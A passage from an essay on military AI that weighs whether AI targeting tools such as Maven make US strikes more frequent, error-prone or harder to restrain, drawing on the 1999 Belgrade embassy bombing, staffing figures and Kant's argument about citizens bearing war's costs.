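Iranians could have a say in the standing rules of war without voting on American targets, which would make any war impossible, including a just one. Those rules would cover how recently an army must have checked its information about a building, who investigates when it hits a school, and what the victims' families may see. States negotiated the Geneva Conventions in this way, and Iran took part. For military AI, Gupta reports that 35 countries endorsed a non-binding declaration on responsible use in February 2026, down from about 60 at each of the two earlier meetings. The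 United States and China did not sign. A say through governments is also worth less to people in countries like Iran, who cannot remove their own government.

### Armed hegemony before AI

Strong states bombed and invaded weak ones long before AI existed. The moral argument above would apply equally to a strike planned without it, so the victims' claim does not depend on AI. AI matters here only if it makes such force more common, harder to resist or harder to control.

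The mistake in Minab has a close precedent. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military office, and its databases still showed the embassy's old address. The American government apologised, sent an envoy to Beijing within six weeks to explain the error, and later paid China and the victims. AI did not cause that error, but the quicker response was due to China's position rather than the absence of AI. China was a nuclear power with a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, while the parents in Minab were citizens of a country at war with the United States.

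AI adds scale and speed. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, reported in 2024 that a US Army unit using Maven needed about 20 people for targeting work that had taken some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Even if the software makes fewer mistakes per strike, an army that strikes more often can make more mistakes in total. If one strike in 1,000 hits a civilian building by mistake, a war of 1,000 strikes would include about one such error, and a war of 13,500 would include 13 or 14. The error rate would have to fall by more than 90% to keep the larger war to about one error.

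AI might reduce civilian harm, for example if a program checked every target against recent images and blocked any that showed a playground. But Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where American forces began using it in December 2017. The evidence that it increased harm is also weak, because the number of strikes that used it is secret and the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes that year. In Minab, officials reportedly ignored the alerts they already had.

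AI may also save soldiers' lives. Air power had already reduced some of the danger, and NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 without losing anyone in combat. But invading or occupying a country still put soldiers at risk, and the deaths of 58,000 Americans in Vietnam helped turn voters against that war. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens who must bear the hardships of a war will hesitate to start one. This hesitation also benefits foreigners, who have no vote. If robots took over patrols and assaults, American voters would have less reason to oppose a war, and fewer soldiers would be there to refuse an unlawful order.

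Other limits on force remain. AI does not supply missiles or fuel, and a model that finds 1,000 targets a day is of little use to an army with 500 missiles. AI also does not make a conquered population obey, though better surveillance might help an occupier find those who resist. It does not stop Iran from attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz, or a nuclear state from threatening to retaliate. Countries with such weapons can still deter an AI hegemon, at least until it learns to disable them, but most countries have no comparable deterrent.
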